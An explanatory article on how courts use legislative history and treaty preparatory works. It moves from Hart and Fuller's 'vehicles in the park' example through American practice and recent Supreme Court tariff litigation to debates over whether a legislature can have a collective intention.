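# Legislative History and Preparatory Works as Aids to Interpreting Rules

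## What are legislative history and preparatory works, and why would a court read them?

Legislative history consists of the committee reports, transcripts of hearings and floor debates, and successive drafts that lawmakers and their staff produce while a bill becomes law. Preparatory works, or *travaux préparatoires*, are the equivalent records for a treaty, which governments produce as they draft and negotiate it. In many countries the term also covers the records behind a statute. Neither kind of record is itself the law. Judges read them mostly because the words of the law do not plainly settle a dispute, and the people who chose those words may have left some sign of what they were trying to do. But people sometimes record legislative history so that it can later influence how others interpret the statute, according to a passage from Black's Law Dictionary quoted in the Congressional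 Research Service's *Federal Legislative History* (2025).

### A rule about vehicles

The standard teaching example is the rule "no vehicles in the park." H.L.A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, used it in a 1957 lecture to argue that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles and roller skates are debatable. Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, disagreed. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he asked how Hart would apply the rule to a working Second World War truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought nobody could tell whether the truck broke the rule without first asking what the rule was for.

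Suppose a town council adopted the rule after a car hit a child on one of the paths. Before the vote, the clerk who drafted it sent the councillors a memo explaining that he meant motor traffic and that cyclists could carry on as before. Now somebody cycles in. The text doesn't settle whether this is allowed, because a bicycle falls in Hart's penumbra. The drafter intended to allow it, as his memo shows. But if the rule's purpose is to keep people on the paths safe, it probably should not be allowed, since a fast bicycle can also injure a child. The answers are different for the memorial truck. It is prohibited under the text because a truck is a vehicle. The drafter's intent gives no answer, because the clerk never thought about war memorials. Under the rule's purpose the truck is allowed, because a truck that never moves endangers nobody.

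The truck is a weak example because, as Schauer (2008) observes in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, one can just about argue that a truck on a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, in which case text and purpose don't conflict. He prefers another of Fuller's inventions, a law that punishes sleeping in a railway station with a five-dollar fine. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off, sitting upright, while waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m. They also arrest a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was not yet asleep. Read literally, the law fines the passenger but not the man with the blanket. Fuller suggests that a judge could do the reverse and still be faithful to the law. Schauer also cites a real case of this kind, *United States v. Kirby* (1868), in which the Supreme Court held that a statute against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer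 who arrested a mail carrier.

A rule's purpose can be hard to identify, though. Fuller remarked that a noisy car is barred from the park whether the rule protects quiet or protects people walking there from injury, so a judge doesn't need to know which aim the council had. A judge does need to know for a bicycle, which is quiet but can hurt people, because it may enter if the council wanted quiet but not if it wanted safety. The judge can guess which aim a sensible council would have had, or look in the council's papers. Resolving this kind of uncertainty is probably the most practical reason to read them.

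There is some experimental work on how ordinary people handle the park rule. In *Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy*, participants looked at pairs of possible vehicles and judged which was the better example of a vehicle, which was the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, or which was the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the wording of the rule and the intention behind it influenced their judgments of violation. But the purpose that people see in a law may differ from the one its makers had. Almeida et al. (2022), in *Purposes in Law and in Life*, conclude that people understand a law's purpose as the practice it currently serves, and that tying purpose to original intentions would depart from this ordinary understanding. If that is right, a judge who goes to the drafting papers to find a law's purpose is looking for something other than what most readers would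 call by that name. (Whether judges ought to care is a separate matter.)

### Three theories of interpretation

*Statutory Interpretation* (Brannon, 2023), a survey written for the United States Congress, lists several reasons why rules are unclear. Legislators may write in general terms to cover situations they cannot foresee, leave details to an agency, settle for vague wording as a compromise, or never think of the situation at all. The court still has to decide the case. Most American judges accept that they should carry out the legislature's choice and not their own, but theories of interpretation differ over what that choice consists of.

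Intentionalism is the view that a judge should find and apply what the lawmakers meant by a rule's words. Textualism is the view that a judge should apply the meaning the words had for a reasonable reader when they became law, whatever the lawmakers privately intended. Purposivism is the view that a judge should read the words to serve the aim the lawmakers had in making the rule.

The current debate in the United States is between textualists and purposivists, who disagree less than it appears. As Brannon explains, both camps accept that the legislature's actual intent about the precise situation before the court is usually unknowable, so both construct an objective substitute. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve by passing the statute, while textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey by using the disputed words. The purposivist's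 legislator is somewhat idealised. Henry Hart (a different Hart) and Albert Sacks, who gave the theory its classic form in the mid-twentieth century, told judges to presume "reasonable men pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably" unless the text unmistakably showed otherwise. Schauer likewise warns against confusing the purpose a reasonable person might see in a law with the mental states of the people who drafted or enacted it. American courts generally use "intent" and "purpose" interchangeably, so the vocabulary of an opinion is a poor guide to the theory behind it.

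The clerk's memo is relevant under all three theories, but in different ways. For an intentionalist, it nearly settles the question if the councillors shared the clerk's view. A purposivist would treat it as evidence of the rule's aim, and might conclude that the council's concern for safety was limited to vehicles with engines. A textualist could use it only as evidence of how people used the word "vehicle" at the time. Justice Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, two leading textualists whom Brannon quotes, accept floor debates for that purpose but give them no more persuasive force than a newspaper or a dictionary.

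### Drafters, adopters and readers

The proviso about the councillors is important because "what they meant" can refer to any of three groups involved with a rule. The drafters, here the clerk, write the words. The adopters, here the councillors, give the words force, usually by voting. Some councillors may have skipped the memo, and one may have voted yes because she wanted the cyclists gone. The readers have to follow the rule, and the cyclist at the gate has seen only the five words on the sign.

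Drafters' intent, strictly, is only what the people who wrote the rule meant. A court can learn something from it about what those who adopted the rule meant, if they knew of that intent and accepted it, but very little about what readers could have understood. Companies' published commitments raise the same questions, including the safety frameworks in which AI developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they will apply.

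### The records of a bill

Nearly every stage of a bill's passage through Congress produces documents. The table follows the sequence described by the Congressional Research Service for a bill that goes through every stage and is signed by the President.

| Stage | Record | Who writes or speaks it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Text of the bill; introductory remarks | The sponsor and cosponsors, with staff | Nobody yet |
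| Committee hearing | Statements and testimony | Committee members and outside witnesses | Nobody; the committee releases the transcript |
| Committee report | Explanation of the bill's purpose and provisions | The committee, mostly through its staff | The committee votes to send the bill forward |
| Floor debate | *Congressional Record* | Individual members | Nobody |
| Passage | Amended text; record of votes | The chamber | A majority of those voting |
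| Conference between the chambers | Agreed text with a joint explanatory statement | Negotiators from both chambers, with staff | A majority of each side's negotiators; both chambers then vote on the text |
| Signature | Final text; sometimes a signing statement | The President writes the statement | The President signs the text |

The records of a bill's history are uneven. Subcommittees often debate and amend a bill at length, but transcripts of those sessions seldom become widely available, so the stage at which the wording changed may have the thinnest record. The House, unlike the Senate, requires a written report when a committee sends a bill forward. The *Congressional Record* is published in a daily edition and, years later, in a bound edition whose text may differ because of editing.

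The table's right-hand column is the most relevant to the distinction between drafters and adopters. Both chambers and the President approve the text, while everything else in the table is approved by a smaller group, one person, or nobody.

The drafts are a partial exception, because a change between one version and the next can be the act of the whole chamber. Lawyers call the record of such changes the bill's drafting history. Suppose the clerk had first written "no motor vehicles" and the council had struck out "motor". That change would be the council's own act and would count heavily against the cyclist, regardless of the memo. Statutory history, by contrast, usually means the earlier enacted versions of a statute and the amendments that changed them. Courts generally give those amendments significant weight, Brannon reports, and many people consider them stronger evidence than other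 records because the earlier version was itself law.

### The records of a treaty

A treaty is not made by a single legislature, and its records vary more. The first draft may come from one government, from the secretariat of an international organisation, or from an expert body such as the United Nations' International Law Commission, which publishes commentaries alongside its draft articles. Delegations then submit written proposals and amendments, on instructions from their governments. At a large conference, the secretariat keeps summary records of the debates, which delegations can usually correct. A drafting committee edits the wording, often in private. The conference adopts the final text by consensus or by vote, and representatives sign it. For many treaties, a state becomes bound only when it later ratifies. Two governments negotiating alone may keep no shared record, only their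 own notes and cables, which the other side has never seen.

The Genocide Convention shows the sequence. The UN Secretariat produced a draft in 1947, a committee of seven states wrote another in the spring of 1948, and the General Assembly's legal committee worked through that text in the autumn before the Assembly adopted the convention in December. The seven-state draft protected political groups along with national, racial and religious ones, but the final text does not. From the final text alone, a reader could wonder whether the omission was an oversight. The drafts and summary records show that the delegations argued about it and deliberately left political groups out.

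Here too the drafters and the adopters can be different parties, in a way that has no close parallel in a legislature. A state that joins a treaty twenty years after the conference accepts the same text as the other parties, but it had no delegate there and may never have looked at the records. International law has its own rule for preparatory works. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties ranks them behind the treaty's text, context and purpose.

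### Admissibility, use and weight

People who argue about these records often confuse three separate questions: whether a court may read the record, what the court may use it for, and how much weight to give it.

A court may be free to consult legislative history or preparatory works, barred from doing so, or allowed to only under a condition, usually that the text is unclear. Brannon reports that American courts have suggested this condition, but judges disagree about when a text is unclear enough. Much of the dispute is then about whether the text is ambiguous. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), the Supreme Court's majority found the statute unambiguous and disregarded its legislative history, while Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, found it ambiguous and turned to the history.

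Once the record is open, a court can put it to at least four uses, and Brannon gives American examples of each:

- **Resolving a doubt.** In *Pierce v. Underwood* (1988) the Supreme Court relied on a committee report to define the phrase "substantially justified".
- **Confirming a reading** the court has already reached. In *Milavetz, Gallop & Milavetz v. United States* (2010) the Court called the statute unambiguous and then noted that the legislative history pointed the same way.
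- **Showing the purpose**, so that the court can choose between readings the words allow. This is the judge who wants to know whether the park rule was about quiet or about safety.
- **Correcting the text.** At the mild end, in a 1993 banking case, the Court concluded that somebody had put quotation marks in the wrong place in a 1916 statute. At the controversial end is *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), where the Court drew on legislative history and purpose to allow a voluntary affirmative-action plan in the face of arguably clear wording.

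A judge who permits one use of these materials need not permit the others. The judge could consistently accept the clerk's memo as a reason to let the bicycle in, where the word "vehicle" is doubtful, but refuse to consult the council's papers about the truck, where the word is reasonably clear and the papers could help only by overriding it.

How much weight a record carries depends on who wrote it, how many of the adopters knew of it and accepted it, and whether other records contradict it. This is roughly why American judges tend to trust a committee report more than a stray remark on the floor. The clerk's memo would carry a good deal of weight if every councillor had it in front of them during the vote and nobody objected, but much less if it had sat unread in a file. If the councillors read it and then struck "motor" from the draft, the memo would help the other side, as evidence that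 they knew what the clerk wanted and chose something else.

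## How do American courts use committee reports and floor debates?

American judges use these questions about authorship and knowledge to roughly rank the records. No statute or court rule prescribes this ranking, and judges depart from it when a document is unusually clear or unusually suspect. Brannon attributes even the familiar preference for committee reports over stray floor remarks only to some judges.

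### The usual ranking

Courts usually give conference reports the most weight. Members of both chambers vote on the negotiated text without being able to amend it. The accompanying joint statement is the last explanation they have before voting, and the only one that people from both chambers wrote together. Many bills never go to conference, and for those, courts give the most weight to the reports of the ordinary committees.

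The Supreme Court gave the standard reason for trusting committee reports in *Zuber v. Allen* (1969) and repeated it in *Garcia v. United States* (1984). A report reflects the considered, collective understanding of the members who drafted and studied the bill. It is also the source that busy members outside the committee are most likely to consult before voting, if only through staff.

Statements by the bill's sponsors and floor managers rank next. These members know the bill better than most of their colleagues, who can object to their explanation before the vote. But a sponsor trying to win votes may describe the bill narrowly to a nervous colleague and broadly to an enthusiast. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Court warned that one legislator's remarks, even the sponsor's, do not control a statute's meaning.

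Remarks by other members count for less, since each of them casts one vote out of 535 and may be speaking to a nearly empty chamber. Judges are especially wary of a bill's opponents, who have a reason to exaggerate what it would do. Hearings rank lower still. Most of the speakers are outside witnesses with no vote, and they are often discussing a draft that the committee later changes. (An exception is a witness who wrote the provision in dispute, if the committee then adopted it unaltered.)

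### Statements made after the vote

Courts give the least weight to statements of intent that lawmakers make after a statute has passed. The leading case is *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986, a manufacturer that prepares a vaccine properly and gives proper warnings is not liable for side effects that were "unavoidable". The parents of a girl who developed seizures after a vaccination sued the manufacturer, arguing that it could have sold a safer design. The Court had to decide whether a side effect is unavoidable if a different design would have avoided it.

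In support, the parents could cite a 1987 House committee report on a bill to fund the Act's compensation scheme. The committee, which had reported the bill for the 1986 Act only a year earlier, wrote that the Act was not meant to settle which vaccines were unavoidably unsafe, and that this was for the courts to decide.

Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, refused to give this any weight. He called post-enactment legislative history a contradiction in terms. Ordinary legislative history persuades some judges because it may show how legislators understood a text when they voted for it, but a statement made after the vote cannot have affected it. He also pointed out that many federal programmes depend on later funding bills. If courts treated the reports on those bills as evidence, committees could revise old statutes without enacting anything. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting,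 thought the 1987 report deserved attention because the Act's limits on lawsuits took effect only once Congress had voted the money.

Sotomayor's argument is better than the usual case for relying on a later statement, but it still depends on a committee's account of a decision the whole Congress had already made. Courts treat a later *statute* differently. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court gave great weight to legislation that declared what an earlier act meant, because Congress had enacted the clarification. When a committee reports what it meant last year, a judge has little means of telling whether it is remembering accurately or has changed its mind.

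### The English rector

*Church of the Holy Trinity v. United States* (1892) shows how much a committee report can influence a court. In 1887 a New York church hired an English clergyman, E. Walpole Warren, as its rector, and he moved to the United States to take up the post. The federal government sued the church for a penalty under an 1885 statute on contract labour, which made it unlawful to help bring a foreigner into the country under an existing contract to perform "labor or service of any kind". The statute exempted actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not clergymen.

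Justice David Brewer, writing for a unanimous Court, conceded that the church's contract fell within these words. But he argued that an act can be within the letter of a statute and still not be covered, because it is outside the statute's spirit and its makers' intention. To find that intention, he started with the title, which mentioned only "labor", a word people seldom use for a clergyman's work. He then turned to the problem Congress had faced, which was employers shipping in large numbers of cheap, unskilled workers.

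Brewer then turned to the committee reports. The Senate committee had written that it would have preferred "manual labor" and "manual service". It left the wording alone because it wanted the bill to pass before the session ended and believed the words would be read as covering only manual work anyway. Brewer took the committee's belief as good evidence of what Congress intended. He added a long passage on the religious character of the American people to show that Congress could not have wanted to keep clergymen out, and the church won.

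The committee's report is very precise about the disputed phrase, which makes it much better evidence than most. But it also shows that the committee noticed the words were too broad, knew how to narrow them, and asked the Senate to vote on the broad version. The exemptions count against Brewer's reading too, since a law about manual work would not need an exemption for lecturers and singers. The committee's excuse for tolerating the phrase was that it was in a hurry, but as the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule emphasised in 1998, the Senate did not pass the bill that session. It took the bill up again months later and amended it, but kept "labor or service of any kind". The excuse therefore no longer applied to the version that became law.

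### How citation became routine

*Holy Trinity* became the leading authority for citing legislative history in American courts, though it was an odd choice. American judges had earlier followed an English rule against using such material, and Parrillo (2013) points out in *Leviathan and Interpretive Revolution* that Brewer departed from the rule without mentioning it. Lawyers did not rush to cite legislative history after the decision.

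Parrillo counted citations to legislative history in the Supreme Court's statutory cases for every fifth year from 1900 to 1950, and then for every year from 1930 to 1945. The share of cases with at least one citation rose slowly to 20% by 1935, then jumped to 44% in 1940. The number of citations per statutory case quadrupled from 1935 to 1940, and the annual figures show that the jump came almost exactly in 1940. Courts therefore made little use of legislative history for nearly half a century after *Holy Trinity*, although they were free to use it.

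One reason the Supreme Court cited more legislative history after 1940 is that President Franklin Roosevelt had appointed new Justices. They tended to think that legal texts often leave judges with a policy choice, and that the legislative record could guide it. But Parrillo found that the older Justices also cited much more legislative history after 1940 than they had before, so the new appointments cannot fully explain the increase.

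His main explanation is that federal agencies could do the research more easily than ordinary law firms. A lawyer had to know which documents mattered, get hold of them, and search volumes with poor indexes or none. The *Congressional Record* grew from 10,000 pages for the Congress of 1879–81 to 38,000 for that of 1939–41. An ordinary firm would have to do this research for a single case, while an agency that administered one statute could do it once and reuse the results for years. Roosevelt's New Deal had greatly enlarged the agencies. Their officials also knew the record because they had produced much of it. They testified at hearings, helped draft bills, and ghostwrote committee reports and speeches for members of Congress.

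To test this, Parrillo compared the citations in the Court's opinions from 1940 to 1945 with those in the lawyers' briefs. The federal government filed briefs in 78% of the statutory cases in his sample, and these cases contained 86% of the citations to legislative history. The table shows where else those citations appeared.

| Where the Court's citation also appeared | Share of citations |
|---|---|
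| Only in the federal government's brief | 33% |
| In the government's brief and at least one other | 22% |
| Only in a brief from somebody else | 10% |
| In no brief | 34% |

A match between a citation and a brief does not prove that the Justice took the citation from the brief, and a third of the citations came from somewhere else, presumably the Justices and their clerks. Still, citations found only in the government's brief were more than three times as common as those found only in other parties' briefs, which is hard to explain unless the government's lawyers found much of the material the Justices cited. In cases without a federal brief, the share of citations that matched no brief rose to 55%. The theory also fits the state courts, which made little use of legislative history in the 1940s because state legislatures published very little of it.

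If Parrillo is right, the routine use of legislative history started with an interested party. Agencies helped write the record and then cited it to the Court as evidence of what Congress wanted. This gives some early support to the later complaint that insiders can plant statements in the record, though it doesn't make the record false.

### The decline since the 1980s

In the 1980s, legislative history appeared in more than half of the Supreme Court's opinions on federal statutes. By 2013, according to Parrillo, that share had fallen by more than half, and the number of citations per statutory case had fallen even more steeply. The decline was more than a return to earlier levels, since one careful study he cites found that the share of opinions using legislative history rose from the 1950s to the 1980s and then dropped well below its 1950s level.

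Several other researchers have found a decline in the Court's use of legislative history. Jorge Carro and Andrew Brann counted the Court's citations from 1938 to 1979 and found growing reliance on it. Koby (1999), in *The Supreme Court's declining reliance on legislative history*, extended their work to the years 1980 to 1998 and found that reliance fell overall. Bruhl (2024), in *Supreme Court Litigators in the Age of Textualism*, cites two studies of longer periods as evidence of the same decline. David Law and David Zaring's study covered 1953 to 2006, and an earlier study by Bruhl covered 1975 to 2016.

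The total number of citations will fall if the Court hears fewer cases, as it did from the late 1980s, or if a Justice who wrote long footnotes retires. Both of Parrillo's measures adjust for the number of statutory cases, so a smaller caseload cannot explain the drop he reports.

Koby concluded that Scalia was a significant factor in the Court's declining use of legislative history, and the timing of the decline is consistent with his arrival in 1986. Scalia argued that legislative history is not law because Congress never enacts it, and that judges can always find something in it to support the result they want. His colleagues never formally adopted his view that courts should ignore the material, but many of them became half-hearted about using it. In a 2015 dissent, for example, Justice Elena Kagan offered some legislative history "for those who care about it" and called it extra icing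 on a cake she had already frosted.

Lawyers changed their approach less than judges did. Bruhl examined more than 8,000 briefs that parties filed in the Supreme Court over thirty-five years and found that lawyers had added dictionaries and other textualist tools to their arguments but mostly kept the legislative history. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Court, relied on it especially heavily, much as government lawyers had in the 1940s. The Justices therefore still receive a good deal of legislative history, but they often leave it out of their opinions.

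### The tariff case

The Supreme Court's decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* illustrates current practice because several Justices read the same few reports and used them differently. The case concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which allows the President to "regulate … importation" of foreign property during a declared emergency. President Donald Trump had relied on those words to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. In February 2026 the Court held, six to three, that the Act did not authorize the tariffs.

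Congress had added the disputed words in 1941 to an earlier statute, the Trading with the Enemy Act. President Richard Nixon put a 10% surcharge on most imports in 1971, and a specialist appeals court upheld it under that statute in *Yoshida* in 1975. Congress reused the words in the new Act in 1977, and the House committee's report that year mentioned both the surcharge and the court's decision.

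The government therefore argued that Congress knew the words covered tariffs when it repeated them. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, used the records only to rebut opposing arguments. He answered in a footnote that the report hardly helped the government even at face value, because the committee had complained that successive Presidents had "seized upon the open-endedness" of the old provision and turned it into something its makers had not envisioned in 1917. He added that Congress's knowledge of one appeals court decision could not show that the words had acquired a settled meaning. He also dismissed a separate argument, about the President's wartime powers, partly because it depended on inferences from "scant legislative history".

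Kagan agreed with the result and wrote separately, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson. She based her conclusion on the text and on how Congress normally delegates power over tariffs, then cited the two 1977 committee reports in a footnote as "yet more proof". The Senate committee had summarised the President's power as the power to "control or freeze property transactions", and the House committee had described it similarly. Kagan had joked in 2015 about using legislative history this way, to confirm a conclusion.

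Jackson also wrote alone, arguing that the Supreme Court should have started with these reports. She relied on two from 1941 and two from 1977. The 1941 committees said they wanted to strengthen the existing system for freezing foreign-owned property, and in her view the 1977 reports showed that Congress still had the same aim. Tariffs fell outside that aim because they raise revenue and do not freeze anything. She defended her method partly by citing a 2013 study of congressional drafting by Abbe Gluck and Lisa Bressman as evidence that lawmakers pay more attention to committee reports than to the text to learn what a bill means.

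Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, cited the House report for the opposite conclusion. He wrote that he was using the report only to show, as a historical fact, that members of Congress knew about Nixon's surcharge and the decision upholding it, not to determine what the Act meant. From that fact he inferred how Congress and the public would have understood the words in 1977. The distinction is defensible in theory, since a textualist may ask what informed readers knew at the time, but in practice it let a committee report support a conclusion about meaning.

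Thomas's separate dissent was about whether the Constitution allows Congress to delegate such a power. He cited no committee reports on the Act, but to show what the framers thought about delegation, he cited an amendment that James Madison proposed at the Constitutional Convention of 1787 and the delegates' stated reasons for rejecting it.

Both Roberts's opinion and Kagan's discussed the Act's legislative history, though mostly in footnotes. Balls and Strikes, a website critical of the Court's conservatives, incorrectly reported that neither opinion discussed it at all.

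Jackson's evidence is weaker than she suggests. In the passages she quotes, no committee wrote that the President could not impose tariffs. The House committee wrote "regulate or freeze", which repeats the disputed verb. A one-line summary of a long provision can also omit a power without denying that it exists. I think most readers would agree that the reports fit her reading better than Kavanaugh's, but they are far from showing that Congress had "already told us" the answer, as she put it. They also probably did not change any votes, since Jackson had joined Kagan's opinion, which reached the same result without needing them.

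### Legislative history at second hand

Counting citations to legislative history misses cases where judges rely on it indirectly. A court can cite an older decision for a statute's purpose when the older court took that purpose from a committee report. Gluck calls this laundering in *Legislative history lives on* (April 2026).

Her best evidence is an admission by Judge Gregory Katsas, a textualist on the federal appeals court in Washington, that he avoided citing legislative history directly. He had dissented in *Fischer v. United States*, a case about whether prosecutors could use a financial-corruption statute against people who attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and wanted to describe the Enron accounting scandal that had led Congress to pass the statute. The briefs cited the legislative history for this, but Katsas cited a page of *Yates v. United States* (2015) where Justice Ruth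 Bader Ginsburg had relied on that same history. He told a panel in 2026 that he "didn't want to create a side show" about a conservative judge citing legislative history.

Gluck finds the same pattern in the Supreme Court:

- In *Quarles v. United States*, Kavanaugh quoted an earlier case, *Taylor*, on why Congress had "singled out burglary" in a sentencing law. The *Taylor* Court had learned this from hearings and committee reports.
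- In *Wisconsin Bell v. United States ex rel. Heath*, Thomas took the purpose of the False Claims Act from decisions of 1943 and 1958 that had both drawn on legislative history.
- In *ZF Automotive v. Luxshare*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett quoted a sentence from a 2004 opinion by Ginsburg. Ginsburg had been quoting a Senate report, which Barrett did not cite.

These three examples are weaker evidence than Katsas's story. Judges often quote precedents, and a textualist could reply that Barrett was relying on the authority of an earlier Court, not a Senate committee. Gluck also gives examples rather than a count, which makes it hard to tell how common the practice is. But whatever the judge's motive, information from the committee has reached the new decision, and a reader who sees only the precedent has no reason to ask whether the original report was reliable. The influence of legislative history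 has probably fallen by less than the citation studies suggest.

### Whether it will return

Courts may also return to citing legislative history openly. In *Does legislative history have a judicial future?* (March 2026), White attributes the decline both to Scalia's criticism and to *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984), under which courts deferred to a federal agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. Before *Chevron*, judges often consulted committee reports to work out what an obscure regulatory statute meant. Afterwards, they could accept the agency's view. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must again find the best meaning themselves, and lawyers will offer them legislative history as evidence of it.

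The argument is plausible, but it probably overstates the effect of *Chevron*. Courts applying that decision still had to ask first whether Congress had settled the question, and the Justices examined the legislative history at some length in *Chevron* itself. Deference to agencies also does not explain why judges cited less legislative history in cases where no agency had interpreted the statute. Even if judges must again resolve more statutory questions themselves, they may not return to citing legislative history as often, particularly if they trained after Scalia's criticism had become orthodox.

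White hopes that it won't. He agrees with Scalia that legislative history almost never decides a case and that it tempts judges to be creative. But he thinks textualists should answer Jackson, because she uses their own argument about judicial restraint against them. In her view, a judge who ignores Congress's explanation has to guess what Congress wanted, and is then more likely to substitute a personal view of what the law should be. White expects the dispute to come up most often in the lower courts, over old and obscure statutes.

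## Can a legislature have an intention, and can its records carry legal authority?

Lawyers who start citing committee reports again in those lower-court cases will face two objections of principle that apply even when a report is honest and accurate. One is that a body of several hundred people has no single intention for a report to reveal. The other is that Congress never enacted the report, so it has no legal authority.

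### Why a majority may not want anything in particular

Max Radin, an American legal scholar, made the classic argument against collective intention in 1930. When a statute uses a general word such as "vehicle", a court may have to decide whether it covers a bicycle. Radin thought legislators could share an intention about the bicycle only if they had the same particular cases in mind when they voted. He put the chance of that among several hundred people at practically nothing. He argued that two or three people draft the words, many members oppose them, and those who vote in favour often have different ideas about what they mean.

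In "Congress Is a 'They,' Not an 'It'" (1992), the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used voting theory to argue that a majority may lack clear preferences even if every member has them. Suppose the park's council has three members choosing among a ban on all vehicles including bicycles, a ban on motor vehicles only, and no rule.

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
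| Adams, who wants the paths as safe as possible | Full ban | Motor ban | No rule |
| Brown, who cycles and dislikes cars | Motor ban | No rule | Full ban |
| Clark, who dislikes rules but thinks any rule should treat everyone alike | No rule | Full ban | Motor ban |

Adams and Clark prefer the full ban to the motor ban. Adams and Brown prefer the motor ban to no rule. But Brown and Clark prefer no rule to the full ban, so every option loses to another by two votes to one, which is called a voting cycle. If the council first compares the motor ban with no rule, the motor ban wins and then loses to the full ban. If it first compares the full ban with no rule, the motor ban wins in the end. If it first compares the two bans, no rule wins in the end. Whichever option enters last wins, so a chair who knows the councillors' preferences can pick the outcome by setting the agenda.

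Suppose the full ban passes. A court might conclude that the council badly wanted bicycles out of the park, even though two of the three councillors would have preferred no rule. Vote trading also hides preferences, since a member may support a bill she dislikes in return for a colleague's vote on something else. Members who favour the same bill may have opposite reasons. Doerfler (2017), in *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, imagines one legislator who backs a policy because she expects it to work and another who backs it because he expects it to fail but wants the political cover.

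James Landis, who answered Radin the same year, distinguished two senses of "intent": the meaning that legislators intend their words to have, and the purpose they hope to achieve by enacting them. The voting cycle defeats only an inference about what the majority wanted to achieve. All three councillors understand that the full ban covers bicycles, so they agree about its meaning. The cycle is therefore a problem for purposivists, but not for a judge who asks how the members understood the words. It is also unclear how common cycles are. The legal scholars Daniel Farber and Philip Frickey objected that Congress is far more stable than the theory predicts. The theory's defenders replied that cycles may be common but hidden, because they arise at earlier stages of the legislative process.

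### Intending what nobody thought of

Radin's argument assumes that a person can intend only what he has in mind. In *Legislative Intent* (1966), the philosopher Mac Callum tested this idea with a story about a man who needs ashtrays for a meeting in a building he has never visited. He asks his assistant to bring back all the ashtrays he can find. The assistant returns with none, explaining that his employer could not have been thinking of any he found.

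This is absurd, because the employer plainly did intend him to bring those ashtrays, even though he had not thought about them. The employer had not thought about built-in ashtrays or ones in use either, but he did not intend to have them ripped off the walls or snatched from people who were smoking. Mac Callum's explanation is that the employer would have made an exception for these if they had occurred to him. By this test, a clerk who never thought about war memorials did not intend to ban the truck if he would obviously have exempted it. Councillors can also share an intention about bicycles without each having pictured one.

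The test helps least in the cases courts find hardest. If the assistant finds something only vaguely like an ashtray, Mac Callum accepts that there may be no answer to whether the employer wanted it. Guessing what exceptions someone would have made also requires knowing that person fairly well, and a judge may know very little about the members of a Congress that sat fifty years ago.

Mac Callum found that nearly everyone in the debate, including sceptics, was willing to say that a legislature has an intention if every member of the majority that passed the bill had it. But courts read what a few members wrote or said and presume that the others agreed, without trying to find out whether they did. Some scholars therefore rely on a statute's broad purpose, on which agreement seems more likely. Mac Callum was unconvinced, because a legislator may not have a certain purpose even if she knows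 that people expect her to have it.

The courts' practice makes more sense if legislators delegate the details to committees. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1935 that members of Congress form their own views about a bill's general purposes but accept the committees' work on the details, since legislation could not go on otherwise. If so, a committee's intention about the details is also the intention of Congress. But we would still have to show that the whole body agreed to delegate, which raises the original problem again. Committees also differ from ordinary agents. An estate agent with authority to sell a house can bind the owner, but a committee's draft has no legal effect until the legislature votes for it.

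### Companies and shared plans

People often attribute intentions to groups. Justice Breyer, defending legislative intent in a 2010 book, pointed out that companies, cities, armies and bar associations buy, sell, promise and undertake things intentionally. The legal philosopher Richard Ekins has defended legislative intent at greater length, and *The Best of All Possible Congresses*, in the New Rambler Review, accepts his argument that adding up individual intentions is the wrong approach.

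Doerfler explains why with an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. Two strangers who happen to walk side by side through a park each intend to walk through it, but they do not intend to walk together, so matching intentions are not enough for a shared one. Nor does a group need matching intentions about every detail. If two friends agree to take a trip and one lets the other choose the destination, they may be jointly committed to going to Lisbon even though one of them has never thought about Lisbon. Similarly, a company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its employees have never heard of, because they accept that its chief lawyer decides such matters.

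This is a good answer to Shepsle, but Doerfler thinks Congress still has almost no intentions beyond the bare intention to enact the text. Its members have never agreed to treat a sponsor's or a committee's understanding of a bill as their own. In surveys, congressional staff disagree about whether committee reports are reliable. If members amend a committee's bill on the floor, nothing settles whose understanding governs the combined text.

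Doerfler makes exceptions for matters on which Congress has adopted a formal rule. The Dictionary Act, for example, provides that "person" normally includes corporations in federal statutes, so Congress can be said to intend this whether or not anyone thinks about it. The rules of both chambers also forbid a conference committee to change wording on which the chambers have already agreed. Victoria Nourse, a law professor, argues that courts should therefore presume that any new wording from the conference does not change the substance, and Doerfler accepts this. But Nourse goes much further in her book *Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy*. She dismisses Radin's argument as "cheap intent skepticism", because groups like Congress do make decisions, and courts can look for the meaning of a decision in its context without imagining what anyone was thinking.

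Doerfler's contrast with companies is persuasive, but Mac Callum had noticed that courts could partly supply the missing agreement. If judges use committee reports predictably, and members know this, then a member who disagrees with a report has a reason to object before the vote, so her silence is some evidence that she accepts it. Mac Callum thought the courts of his day were still too unpredictable for this to work well. The argument was probably strongest when judges routinely cited reports, and it has weakened as they have stopped.

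Giving up on legislative intent altogether is also hard. Under the War Powers Resolution, the President must stop using the armed forces in hostilities within sixty days unless Congress "has declared war". Congress declared war on Japan in 1941, but nobody thinks this lets a President fight indefinitely today. Readers know that a declaration must concern the present conflict because they understand what Congress was trying to do. Doerfler proposes treating legislative intent as a useful fiction. A judge pretends that a statute has a single author and asks what anyone reading it would take that author to have intended.

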